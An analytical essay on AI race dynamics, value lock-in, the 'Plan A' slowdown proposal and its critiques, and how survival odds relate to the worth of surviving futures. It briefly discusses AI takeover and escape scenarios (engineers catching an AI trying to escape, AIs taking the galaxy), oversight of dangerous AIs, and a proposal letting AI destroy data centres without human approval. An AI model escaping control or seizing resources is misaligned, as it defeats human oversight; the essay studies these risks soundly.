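If whoever reaches a star first gets to keep it, this would be a strong reason to race. If two groups launch equally fast craft from Earth and one launches a month earlier, it arrives a month earlier everywhere, so a group with a tiny lead could claim every star. Better engines could make up for a late start. Over 1,000 light years, a craft travelling at 99% of the speed of light can leave ten years after one travelling at 98% and still arrive first. But a group in a hurry might not want to count on having better engines than its rival.

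Other rules have their own problems. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time. In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, everyone gets a share of space to keep or sell, with a ban on slavery and torture. A commenter objects that this gives large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replies that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than fighting wars over religion.

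Strong defences could also preserve variety, because they stop large groups from conquering small ones. How much variety lasts depends on how many groups with different values hold secure territory. Thousands of such groups would preserve a wide range of values even if no territory ever changed its own, whereas most of the alternatives would be lost if there were only two.

### How a slowdown could cause lock-in

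Hanson's objection to the long reflection, that whoever enforces it might keep the power, also applies to a slowdown. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) warns about the simplest version, in which a single organisation develops all advanced AI. That would end the race, but it could make one group's power permanent and remove the competitors who guard against misuse.

Many proposals for pacing rely on controlling chips, because few companies can make them. Those companies are already powerful. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) finds that concentration rises further up the AI supply chain, from models towards the inputs they depend on. It cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power. If a slowdown limits the supply of chips to licensed companies,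 those companies could use their profits to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

Restricting access to the best models could have the same effect. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that restricting access in the name of safety lets a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier.

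Monitoring is a risk too. A government that can see what every large data centre is doing can find a secret AI project, but it can also read an opposition party's campaign plans if the party wrote them with AI. Even temporary monitoring could help leaders reach lock-in escape velocity. A slowdown also gives dictatorships that are behind in AI more time to catch up.

### Plan A's safeguards

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) recommends a plan meant to slow AI down without concentrating power. It is written as a story in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

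Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres both can inspect. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Around 2040, once they are very sure that AI systems are trustworthy, they give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still make policy.

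If either country cheats, the other can destroy its data centres. The American ones are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones are in Canada. A country that used this power would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers this an improvement on plans that let a few actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves.

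The main safeguard against concentrated power is "total research transparency", which the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sets out in detail. Developers would immediately publish nearly all their code, algorithms and experiments, but keep the trained models secure. Companies in many countries could then catch up with the leaders. Outsiders could check whether a developer had trained secret loyalties into a model, and courts and voters could see whether regulators were treating companies fairly. As in Gan's model, immediate publication would also give developers less reason to race.

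This openness would help secret projects too. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 47% if auditors published filtered reports and 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. It accepts the extra leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argues for making AI research secret instead. Another replies that only the American and Chinese governments would then have the newest algorithms, and that each could use them in secret.

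The plan is also meant to be reversible, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in introducing an 80,000 Hours interview about it. The two countries could stop raising the ceiling at any time if something went wrong. But nobody could make published algorithms secret again, and it might be just as hard to take nuclear weapons back from an AI with the final say over them.

### The case against Plan A

Plan A describes in detail how the two governments would watch each other but includes very little about how they would settle disagreements. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a scene in which American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other before eventually agreeing on a ban. More generally, the plan bans whatever most countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". Alexander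 describes the countries other than the US and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

The critic suspects that the plan lacks a voting rule because China would tend to reject any rule the US would accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, similarly argues that fearing the same disaster does not settle who sets the limits or how countries share the gains. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replies that muddling through with public information would still be a big improvement on the present, and invites better ideas. He is probably right about the improvement, but two leaders would still make many of the most important decisions for everyone else.

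The critique also objects to the surveillance. Plan A would guarantee that nobody stores users' conversations, but only for computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Computing power without that guarantee could reach the equivalent of 100 billion H100s, a million times as much. If most business and politics runs on AI, whoever has access to the unprotected conversations can watch nearly everything. The plan also has few defences against a country that stores conversations it promised to delete, though it has elaborate ones against a country that abandons the deal.

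Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, adds that states have been behind past horrors more often than companies. He thinks Plan A would hand states the structures they need for repression. The AI Futures Project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public and foreign governments see too. This answer is only partly convincing. One reader of the critique notes that the US government currently needs a good reason to demand records of conversations, or has to lie about having one. With direct access to the hardware, it would not have to request those records.

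Perhaps the most fundamental objection, from another reader, is that for any plan that slows AI and spreads power, there is a nearly identical plan in which the people in charge keep the power. For example, the US and China could keep the inspections but drop the privacy rules, and it is hard to see who would stop them. Someone in the same discussion replies that power shared among several governments, some of them democratic, would still be far better than a single global dictator.

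The safeguards might well be the first part of the plan to be dropped. A METR employee writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that full transparency would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. One of the plan's defenders says in the discussion of the reply to Krier that the plan does not depend on full transparency. A version without it might slow AI just as well, but would do much less to prevent concentrated power. Several separate companies might not remain either. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would leave it in private hands.

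The plan could also fail partway through. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson notes that the plan lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff that would originally have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster). A project that secretly broke the deal might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could react.

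China would also be a much stronger competitor by then. Published algorithms would let it catch up in research, and its share of the world's computing power would rise from 8% to 20%, while America's would fall from 80% to 35%. Davidson thinks a decisive advantage for China would probably lead to a single global dictator. He is still sympathetic to Plan A, because he expects it to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this danger. By these figures, all other countries together would go from 12% of computing power to 45%, which might give them more influence than a formal vote would.

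Davidson would prefer to start by limiting chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, because countries could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. He also worries that leaders would hesitate to punish a cheater if it meant wrecking their own economies, so he suggests that AI systems could destroy the data centres without human approval. That might make the deal more stable, but AI systems would then be enforcing it, and people could find it very hard to change.

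### When competition keeps values open

Competition lowers the risk of lock-in when a competitor that falls behind can recover. If an AI company loses customers because people distrust its models' values, it can change the models and win the customers back. Meanwhile, people can use another company's AI. Having several suppliers also makes a coup harder. This protection works best while institutions still need people's work, money or votes.

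Competition raises the risk of lock-in when falling behind even once means losing for good. A country that expects its rival to dominate it forever might abandon values that slow its growth, or rush into a permanent treaty while it still has bargaining power. A fast takeoff makes this fear more reasonable, as does any rule that lets the first group to reach a star system keep it.

An extra competitor can therefore help or harm. A third country with equally good AI makes it harder for two others to divide the future between them. But it also gives them another reason to hurry if all three believe that only the first to finish will have any say.

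## How survival odds and the worth of surviving futures are linked

A fast takeoff and an intense race could lower both people's chance of survival and the worth of their future if they survive. The worlds most likely to suffer a catastrophe would then tend to have the least valuable futures even if they avoided it, so preventing a catastrophe would be worth less than it looks. How much less depends on why some worlds with an intense race survive and others do not.

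### Two kinds of world

Suppose the world is equally likely to be a raced world, where developers rush through takeoff, or a paced world, where they slow down together. The table gives invented figures for each, with value again as a fraction of the best feasible future.

| | Raced worlds | Paced worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival (s) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Value if people survive (v) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
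| Expected value (s × v) | 0.02 | 0.135 | 0.0775 |

Multiplying the average chance of survival by the average value gives 0.065, which is less than the true expected value of 0.0775. The difference is the covariance of s and v, a measure of how much they rise and fall together:

E[s·v] = E[s]·E[v] + Cov(s, v)

E means the average over all the ways things could go, weighted by how likely each is. Each world's difference from the average s is multiplied by its difference from the average v, and the covariance is the average of these products. Raced worlds are 0.25 below average on survival and 0.05 below average on value, while paced worlds are above average by the same amounts. Both products are 0.0125, so the covariance is 0.0125.

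Racing lowers both the odds of survival and the worth of surviving futures, and this link makes the expected value higher than the product of the two averages. The comparison holds those averages fixed, and if half of all worlds are going to have poor values, it is better for those to be the worlds that probably won't survive. Racing is still bad, since the expected value would be 0.135 if every world were paced.

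The simpler formula, probability of survival times value given survival, is still exact if value given survival is averaged over the surviving worlds. Out of 100 worlds, 20 raced ones and 45 paced ones survive, so paced worlds make up 69% of survivors and the average value of a surviving world is 0.119. Multiplying that by the 0.65 probability of survival gives 0.0775 again. Giving raced and paced futures equal weight would produce an average of 0.10, which is wrong because fewer raced worlds survive.

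### What a rescued world is worth

In the same example, 35 of 100 worlds end in catastrophe, of which 30 raced and 5 paced. Because 86% of the lost worlds raced, rescuing one at random produces a future worth about 0.064 on average. The average surviving future is worth 0.119, so using that figure to value a prevented catastrophe counts it at nearly double its true worth.

An asteroid, by contrast, would be as likely to hit a raced world as a paced one. Deflecting one just before takeoff would save a world with an expected value of 0.0775, even though that world would still face the risk of an AI catastrophe. Preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less in this example because the worlds where one would otherwise happen are mostly raced.

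The value of a safety measure also depends on whether it works in paced or raced worlds. Some measures might help only developers who have months to apply them, while others might help even in a rush. Raising survival by two percentage points in paced worlds adds slightly more value (0.003) than raising it by five points in raced ones (0.0025). Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) concludes from this kind of arithmetic that people working on survival should act as if they were optimistic about the value of surviving, because their work does the most good if that optimism is correct.

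In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell give a starker example. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a value of 0.19 if it survives, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a value of 0.01. Somebody who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the future they save has an expected value of only 0.019.

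MacAskill and Trammell compare this with the plain average of 0.10 and conclude that raising the odds of survival is about five times less valuable than it first appears. The gap is even larger when the comparison is with surviving futures, whose average worth is 0.12, more than six times that of a rescued world, because most of them come from the well-run world.

A rescued world may also soon be in danger again because, as MacAskill and Trammell point out, most preventable catastrophes occur in worlds where the risk is high every year. If every world in the raced and paced example faced the same danger a second time, a rescued one would be worth about 0.036 instead of 0.064. MacAskill and Trammell add that a rescue could do harm on some moral views, because people may also be more likely to create suffering on a vast scale in dangerous worlds.

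### What survival is evidence of

All these figures depend on the assumption that a rescued raced world is worth as much as one that survives without help. But raced worlds differ, and whatever lets some of them survive may also affect how much they are worth.

Suppose a quarter of raced worlds have some unusual feature that gives them an 85% chance of survival, while the rest have a 25% chance. The overall chance for raced worlds is still 40%. The unusual worlds might be ones where rivals start cooperating partway through the race, where the AI they train happens to be safe, or where a government seizes every AI project and keeps emergency powers permanently. In each row of the table, the raced worlds that survive without help are worth 0.05 on average, as before.

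| Why the unusual quarter survives | Value of unusual worlds | Value of other raced worlds | Value of a rescued raced world | Value of any rescued world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.039 |
| Luck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.064 |
| Clampdown | 0.02 | 0.084 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The unusual quarter makes up 53% of the raced worlds that survive but only 6% of those that don't, so a rescuer will almost always save a world from outside it. That will be a world without cooperation if cooperation is what saves the unusual quarter, or a world that escaped a clampdown if a clampdown is what saves it. The average survivor is worth 0.119 in every row, so working out what a rescue is worth takes some idea of why worlds survive, as well as good estimates of survival odds and of value given survival.

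Forethought's essay on whether flourishing is predetermined favours something like the first row. It argues that survival and a great future probably go together, because surviving suggests a competent civilisation and competence should help with both. This fits MacAskill and Trammell's argument better than it may appear to, since a civilisation that survives without help is probably more competent than one that needs a rescue. The essay still gives much less weight to competence than to the likelihood that great futures are very hard to reach.

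Which row is most realistic depends partly on how hard it is to align AI, meaning to give it the goals its developers intend. If alignment is easy, careless developers survive along with careful ones, so survival is weak evidence of anything except easy alignment. If it is very hard, few worlds with an AI race survive without either a turn to cooperation or a clampdown, which have opposite effects on how much the surviving future is worth.

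How a catastrophe is averted can also affect how much the surviving future is worth. Suppose engineers at one company catch an AI trying to escape and quietly fix the fault. The race continues, and the future is worth no more than in other worlds that raced. If the same near-disaster became public and persuaded both governments to slow down, the world might become more like one where AI development was paced.

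### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity could survive AI into four groups. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. In alignment stories, powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. In oversight stories, some powerful AIs have dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

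The three philosophers treat these as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. They calculate the chance of destruction given the beliefs of several imaginary people, including one who trusts most in alignment and one who trusts most in a ban. Their figures also imply which kinds of survivor each person should expect.

| Survival story | Believer in alignment: chance it works if earlier ones fail | Share of survivors | Believer in a ban: chance it works if earlier ones fail | Share of survivors |
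|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 13% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 23% | 30% | 55% |
| Alignment | 50% | 46% | 20% | 26% |
| Oversight | 40% | 18% | 10% | 10% |

The chance of destruction is 22% for the believer in alignment and 48% for the believer in a ban. The believer in a ban should expect that people have banned powerful AI in most surviving futures, so their estimate of value given survival depends mainly on how such a ban would affect the world.

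Futures that survive by banning AI could vary a lot in worth. Cappelen and colleagues describe a ban that follows long public debate and compare it to the end of chattel slavery. A world that managed this would probably handle other moral questions well too. But they also describe leaders who ban AI because it threatens a status quo that favours them, which is much closer to premature lock-in. A ban could also follow an accident, or even a faked one. It would have to hold for thousands of years, so somebody would need the power to enforce it for that long. The most radical version they consider would outlaw programming languages.

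Survival through a technical plateau is weaker evidence about people's character, because careless worlds would survive a plateau as easily as careful ones. A plateau would also deprive rulers of the AI systems that could make their values permanent. But the best feasible futures may need technology that such a world can never build, so its future could be worth little even if its values are never locked in. A plateau has become less plausible now that AI is speeding up AI research.

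Alignment in this sense requires very little. An AI that cares only about obscure mathematics would qualify, as would one that leaves for space and ignores people. If AIs took the rest of the galaxy and left humanity the Earth, people could live happily for millions of years and still get almost none of the value that was possible. In some of the stories, AIs even rule the Earth while people live in something like a wildlife refuge. Cappelen and colleagues do not count loss of political control alone as destruction. If permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe, some of their surviving worlds become catastrophes. That lowers the chance of survival but probably raises the average value of the worlds that still count as surviving.

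Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that AIs whose goals conflict with human goals would not necessarily destroy humanity, since countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that countries deter one another, whereas people might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. If Svarc is right about survival and the reply is right about deterrence, people would survive on whatever terms the AI chose.

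Oversight leaves people in charge, but possibly only a few, since whoever runs the monitoring and the off switches could control most of the economy and the army. People who survive this way may not stay safe either. Cappelen and colleagues expect developers who have safe AI to keep making it more powerful, which would create new dangers that the old methods might miss. Under intense competition this seems very likely.

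Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that the stories leave out how well the survivors live. AIs could compete with people for resources until the average human life was so bad that survival was on a par with extinction. She also doubts that a plateau would end the danger. Widespread use of fairly weak AI could gradually make economies and governments fragile, just as years of deregulation made banks fragile before the financial crisis. A later shock could bring them down.

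Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition left out lasting misery but doubt that such misery is likely. AIs that sought resources aggressively enough to push people down to subsistence would probably push them below it, and humanity would die out. This is a reasonable argument against permanent poverty under hostile AIs, but it does not show that surviving futures would be good, because people could live comfortably under values that a few leaders fixed in a hurry.

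### When few worlds survive

The lower the chance of survival, the more unusual the surviving worlds are likely to be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a huge disruption, such as a coup or a war that destroys the data centres, interrupts AI development, and that half of the disrupted worlds survive. If undisrupted worlds have an 80% chance of survival, only 3% of surviving worlds were disrupted, but if undisrupted worlds have a 2% chance, 57% were.

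This makes value given survival much harder to estimate. Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely can't just picture today's institutions with better technology, because those institutions are gone or transformed in most surviving worlds. Surviving worlds would also differ greatly from one another. Giving governments more power over AI companies might help in a world that survived through a wise treaty and do great harm in one that survived through a coup. A law on AI rights passed in 2027 might not outlast the disruption.

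Low odds of survival do not always mean that the surviving worlds are unusual. If survival depended entirely on whether one training run happened to produce a safe AI, the surviving worlds would be ordinary in every other way, however few they were. But most reasons for extreme pessimism involve politics and competition as well as technical luck, so at least some surviving worlds would probably be ones where politics had changed drastically.

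### When the safer worlds have worse values

Survival odds and value can also move in opposite directions. A dominant project with no close rival would have time to test its AI carefully, but a few people could decide alone what the AI should serve. Suppose such worlds have a 95% chance of survival and a value of 0.04, while worlds where several developers share power and take more risks have a 70% chance of survival and a value of 0.16.

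If the two are equally likely, multiplying the averages gives 0.0825, but the true expected value is 0.075, so the covariance is now −0.0075. Power is shared in most of the lost worlds, so a rescued world is worth 0.143 on average, compared with 0.091 for the average survivor. Preventing a catastrophe is therefore worth more than the average survivor's value suggests.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) has a similar example about bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5%. The essay splits the effect of any such choice into two parts:

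change in expected value = (change in survival × old value) + (new survival × change in value)

If the future was worth K before, the world government adds 0.01K by making survival more likely and removes 0.05K through worse values, so it does more harm than good. The essay uses this to argue against Bostrom's principle that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. But the same government would be worth having if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

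Sharing power among AIs could have the opposite effect, making survival more likely but leaving people with less. In a simple model from their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues compare a future with one superintelligent AI to a future with many. Suppose each AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. With only one, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving and gets all the resources if it does. With many, about half are aligned, and if they bargain with the others instead of fighting, humanity is certain to survive with about half the resources. If value is proportional to resources, the two futures have the same expected value. A cautious person would choose the future with many AIs, although it looks worse if the AIs might fight or if the aligned ones are weaker.

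Takeoff speed could also reverse the link between survival odds and the worth of surviving futures. MacAskill and Trammell consider the possibility that AI algorithms can become far more efficient than they are now. Takeoff would then be faster and more dangerous, but survivors could get more value out of every computer. The worlds at greatest risk would often have the most to gain from surviving. MacAskill and Trammell think this consideration is weaker than the one about badly run worlds, but acknowledge that this is debatable.

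A few exceptions like these need not reverse the overall link. Suppose we add the careful but narrow project (95% survival, value 0.04) as a third possibility and keep the original raced and paced worlds as likely as each other. The covariance between survival odds and value stays positive unless the narrow project is more than about 69% likely. A positive link seems more plausible than a negative one, because haste harms both safety and debate. It is probably weaker than in the two-world example, since some ways to make AI safer also concentrate power.

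### Pessimists need not expect worse survivors

Survival and value can be linked across possible worlds or across people. In the first case, the worlds that one person considers dangerous are also worse if they survive. In the second, people who think survival is unlikely also tend to expect less from surviving futures.

Suppose four people agree that surviving raced worlds are worth 0.05 and surviving paced worlds 0.15. Two of them think raced and paced worlds are equally likely but disagree about how hard alignment is. The other two accept the original survival odds of 40% and 90% but disagree about how likely a race is.

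| Belief | Overall chance of survival | Value given survival |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard (10% of raced and 50% of paced worlds survive) | 30% | 0.133 |
| Alignment is easy (80% of raced and 98% of paced worlds survive) | 89% | 0.105 |
| A race is likely (80% of worlds are raced) | 50% | 0.086 |
| A race is unlikely (20% of worlds are raced) | 80% | 0.14 |

Someone who thinks alignment is hard is far more pessimistic about survival than someone who thinks it is easy, but expects better futures if we do survive. This is because hard alignment eliminates most of the worlds where developers race, so the few surviving worlds are mainly ones where development was paced. When people disagree about the race rather than about alignment, the person who is more pessimistic about survival also expects worse surviving futures.

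One commenter on Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, for example, considers estimates of disaster below 10% indefensible. Their main reason is that superhuman AI will be hard to align, and they think social complications add to the risk. The difficulty of alignment alone is no reason to expect survivors to have bad values.

Surveys therefore cannot measure the covariance between survival and the worth of surviving futures by comparing different forecasters' answers. Forecasters who are more pessimistic about survival might expect better surviving futures, even if every forecaster believed that racing made both survival and good values less likely. To measure the covariance, researchers would have to ask each forecaster to estimate both the odds of survival and the worth of surviving futures twice, once assuming a race and once assuming a slowdown.

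## Published estimates of what surviving futures are worth

No published survey has asked forecasters for both numbers under a race and under a slowdown. The closest are rough estimates by MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Each estimated how good the future would be without an AI takeover if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated 2035 above 2027, although Taylor's figures are roughly four to five times MacAskill's. The three scenarios differ in many ways besides takeoff speed, so the estimates are only indirect evidence about speed, and they do not vary race intensity.

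### Four things that have to go right

Taylor and MacAskill simplify by treating every future as either near-best, with a value of 1, or worthless, like a future after an AI takeover. A near-best future then requires four things, and they estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone well:

- **No extreme concentration of power.** Fewer than 20 people never end up controlling almost all of the world's resources.
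- **No other catastrophe.** No engineered pandemic or great-power war, for example, kills everybody or leaves the survivors much less democratic or open-minded.
- **Good-enough values.** Enough people start with values that would lead them to near-best ones if they reflected well.
- **No failure of reflection.** People do not lock in their values too early, suppress important ideas or fall for ideas that corrupt their values. They also manage to trade with people who want different things.

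| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
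| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Recomputed product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Five of the six products are right or nearly right, but Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Both the inputs and the 0.14 appear in the published note, so the mistake could be in either. For instance, a 36% chance of avoiding a failure of reflection, instead of 40%, would give 0.14. If the inputs are correct, Taylor's 2035 future is worth 75% more than her 2045 one, rather than the 93% more given in the note. The order of the three dates stays the same.

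These figures assume only that AI does not take over. They still include the risk of extinction from other causes, so they slightly understate the value of the future given survival. MacAskill thinks other catastrophes reduce the future's expected value by about 3%, with extinction accounting for half of that, so excluding extinction would raise his figures by only about 1.5%.

### Why the middle date comes out best

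Taylor's estimates of who might gain a decisive strategic advantage explain much of the pattern for concentrated power. The last row of the table gives the sum of the risks from the two countries.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of extreme concentration if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Chance that China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
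| Chance of extreme concentration if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Total chance of extreme concentration | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

In 2027, most of the danger comes from a coup in the US. By 2045, nearly all of it comes from China, where Taylor and MacAskill both think a decisive advantage would be much more likely to leave a handful of people in charge. The totals match Taylor's published figures for the first two dates and are within about three percentage points of the published figure for 2045.

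Taylor thinks haste also lowers the value of the 2027 future, because people would be particularly likely to lock in values that are not quite right. Even if more than 20 people shared power after a rapid takeoff, there might be only 100, and a group that small is less likely than a larger one to include anyone with good-enough values.

Taylor and MacAskill disagree about what makes 2045 worse than 2035. Taylor's estimates change most for reflection, where the chance of success falls from 55% to 40%. She worries that AI will spread persuasive ideas that change people's values in ways they would not endorse. MacAskill's figure for reflection hardly changes. He thinks open societies are generally better at letting the best ideas win, but he gives some weight to Taylor's suggestion that a state might need tight control over information to protect people from such persuasive ideas. His estimate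 for 2045 is lower mainly because he thinks people with good-enough values are less likely to have power if China is dominant.

China's growing influence therefore explains only part of the late decline. If China's chance of a decisive advantage in 2045 were still 10%, and the US's were 75%, Taylor's value for that date would rise only from 0.16 to 0.19, still below her figure for 2027. This calculation changes only the first factor, though, and more Chinese influence might also affect the others.

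China's influence may grow because it will have more time to make advanced chips and overtake Western AI companies. It may also be better than the US at rapidly expanding industrial production, which could matter more in a later takeoff. Huawei's current weakness in chip production is evidence against this, but only weak evidence about 2045. If China is unlikely to catch up, the expected value of the future should decline less after 2035.

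### The part that comes from takeoff speed

Forethought gives two reasons to expect slower takeoffs on longer timelines. First, AI will probably automate software research before chip design and production, and software improvements can feed back into AI progress faster, so an early takeoff is more likely to be driven by software improvements. Second, if each advance in AI is difficult or expensive, takeoff starts later and proceeds more slowly.

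But a world that reaches full automation in 2035 also has eight more years of science and philosophy behind it. Its governments and companies have had time to get used to AI, and it may have different leading developers. It has also spent eight more years exposed to wars and pandemics that superintelligence might have helped prevent.

Taylor's figures can be used to isolate part of the effect of speed. If the US coup risk for 2027 is lowered from 22% to the 10% she gives for 2035, and everything else stays fixed, the total chance of extreme concentration falls from 23.7% to 13.5%, and the value of the 2027 future rises by about 13%, from 0.21 to 0.24.

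MacAskill puts the corresponding US risk at 10% to 20%, depending on the year. If he means 20% for 2027 and 10% for 2035, the same substitution adds about 11%.

Even this is only partly an effect of speed. Taylor expects less coup risk in 2035 both because takeoff would be slower and because the world would be better prepared, but she does not say how much each contributes. If a takeoff beginning in 2035 were fast, rules against secret loyalties that did not exist in 2027 might still reduce the risk.

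However, the 13% leaves out the harm that a fast takeoff does by rushing the choice of values. If slower takeoff also accounted for the whole rise in Taylor's good-enough-values factor, from 57% to 65%, the two effects together would add about 29%. Taylor does not attribute the whole rise to speed, so 29% is only a rough guide to the possible size of the combined effect.

The total difference between 2027 and 2035 is a poor estimate of what pacing would achieve. In Taylor's figures for concentrated power, the shift from American to Chinese dominance cancels more than half of the benefit from lower coup risk. A slow takeoff starting in 2027 might bring much of the benefit from lower coup risk without giving China eight more years to catch up. But if only American developers slowed down, they would lose part of their lead.

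### How the link with survival could reverse

Taylor and MacAskill think AI takeover is probably less likely on longer timelines, though they give no odds for the three dates. More people and money would have gone into safety by the time of a later takeoff, and a slower takeoff would make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. The main counterargument is that today's models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing, and a later takeoff might depend on a different kind of AI.

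If they are right about the risk, survival and value both improve between 2027 and 2035. After that, survival keeps improving while value falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% for 2027, 75% for 2035 and 85% for 2045. With Taylor's recomputed values, the covariance between survival and value is about +0.002 if 2027 and 2035 are the only possible dates and equally likely. Adding 2045 as a third equally likely date changes it to about −0.002.

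The sign therefore depends partly on how much weight a forecaster gives to late, slow takeoffs in which authoritarian governments have more influence.

### A fivefold disagreement that leaves the order alone

Taylor's estimate for 2027 is 4.8 times MacAskill's, and her estimates for the later dates are about four times his. Nearly all the gap comes from good-enough values, where she gives 57% for 2027 and he gives 16%. MacAskill puts some weight on the possibility that very few starting values are good enough, perhaps only those of people already somewhat sympathetic to utilitarianism. Someone who thinks many moral traditions would lead to a near-best future could accept the rest of his reasoning and reach a much higher number.

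The disagreement does not matter much for comparing the dates. Dividing all of Taylor's values by five, for example, would not change the ratio between her 2027 and 2035 values. On the recomputed figures, a future without takeover is worth 31% more in 2035 than in 2027 for Taylor and 56% more for MacAskill. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it in a 2027 scenario by about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.6 points on MacAskill's.

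The estimated value of surviving futures matters when comparing the benefit of making survival more likely with the benefit of making those futures better. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.0021 to expected value under Taylor's 2027 figure, but only 0.0004 under MacAskill's. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising value given survival by one percentage point adds 0.008 under either figure. That is about four times the gain from cutting risk under Taylor's figure and 18 times the gain under MacAskill's. These comparisons don't account for how hard either improvement would be to achieve.

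In *Better Futures*, MacAskill had already suggested that the value of the future, given survival, is below 10%, but he did not tie that estimate to takeoff speed or the intensity of competition.

### How far to trust the estimates

Taylor describes her numbers for three of the four factors as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. MacAskill gives his figures to one decimal place, but his reasoning is not precise enough to justify choosing 80.1% over 80%.

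Small changes to Taylor's estimates would reverse her ranking. If she had put good-enough values in 2035 at 60% instead of 65%, and success at reflection at 45% instead of 55%, 2035 would have come out slightly below 2027. She and MacAskill acknowledge that they might have rated short timelines highest on a different day. Before they started, they had expected long timelines to do best.

Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be, because they are colleagues who wrote the note together and influenced each other's reasoning. They have similar assumptions about what makes a future good, so their agreement doesn't show what people in general, or even most AI forecasters, would say.

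Both think some country will very probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Taylor's figures imply a 95% chance in 2027 and 85% at the later dates, which is hard to reconcile with the obstacles of nuclear deterrence and slow weapons production. This assumption affects the size of the estimates more than their order. If each country's chance were halved, Taylor's value would be 0.24 for 2027 and 0.31 for 2035.

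The assumption that a future is either near-best or worthless matters more. If futures that fail one of the four tests are worth 10% of the best on average, instead of nothing, Taylor's 2035 future is worth 20% more than her 2027 one, rather than 31% more. MacAskill's is worth 16% more, rather than 56%. Taylor's value for 2027 is then only about twice MacAskill's.

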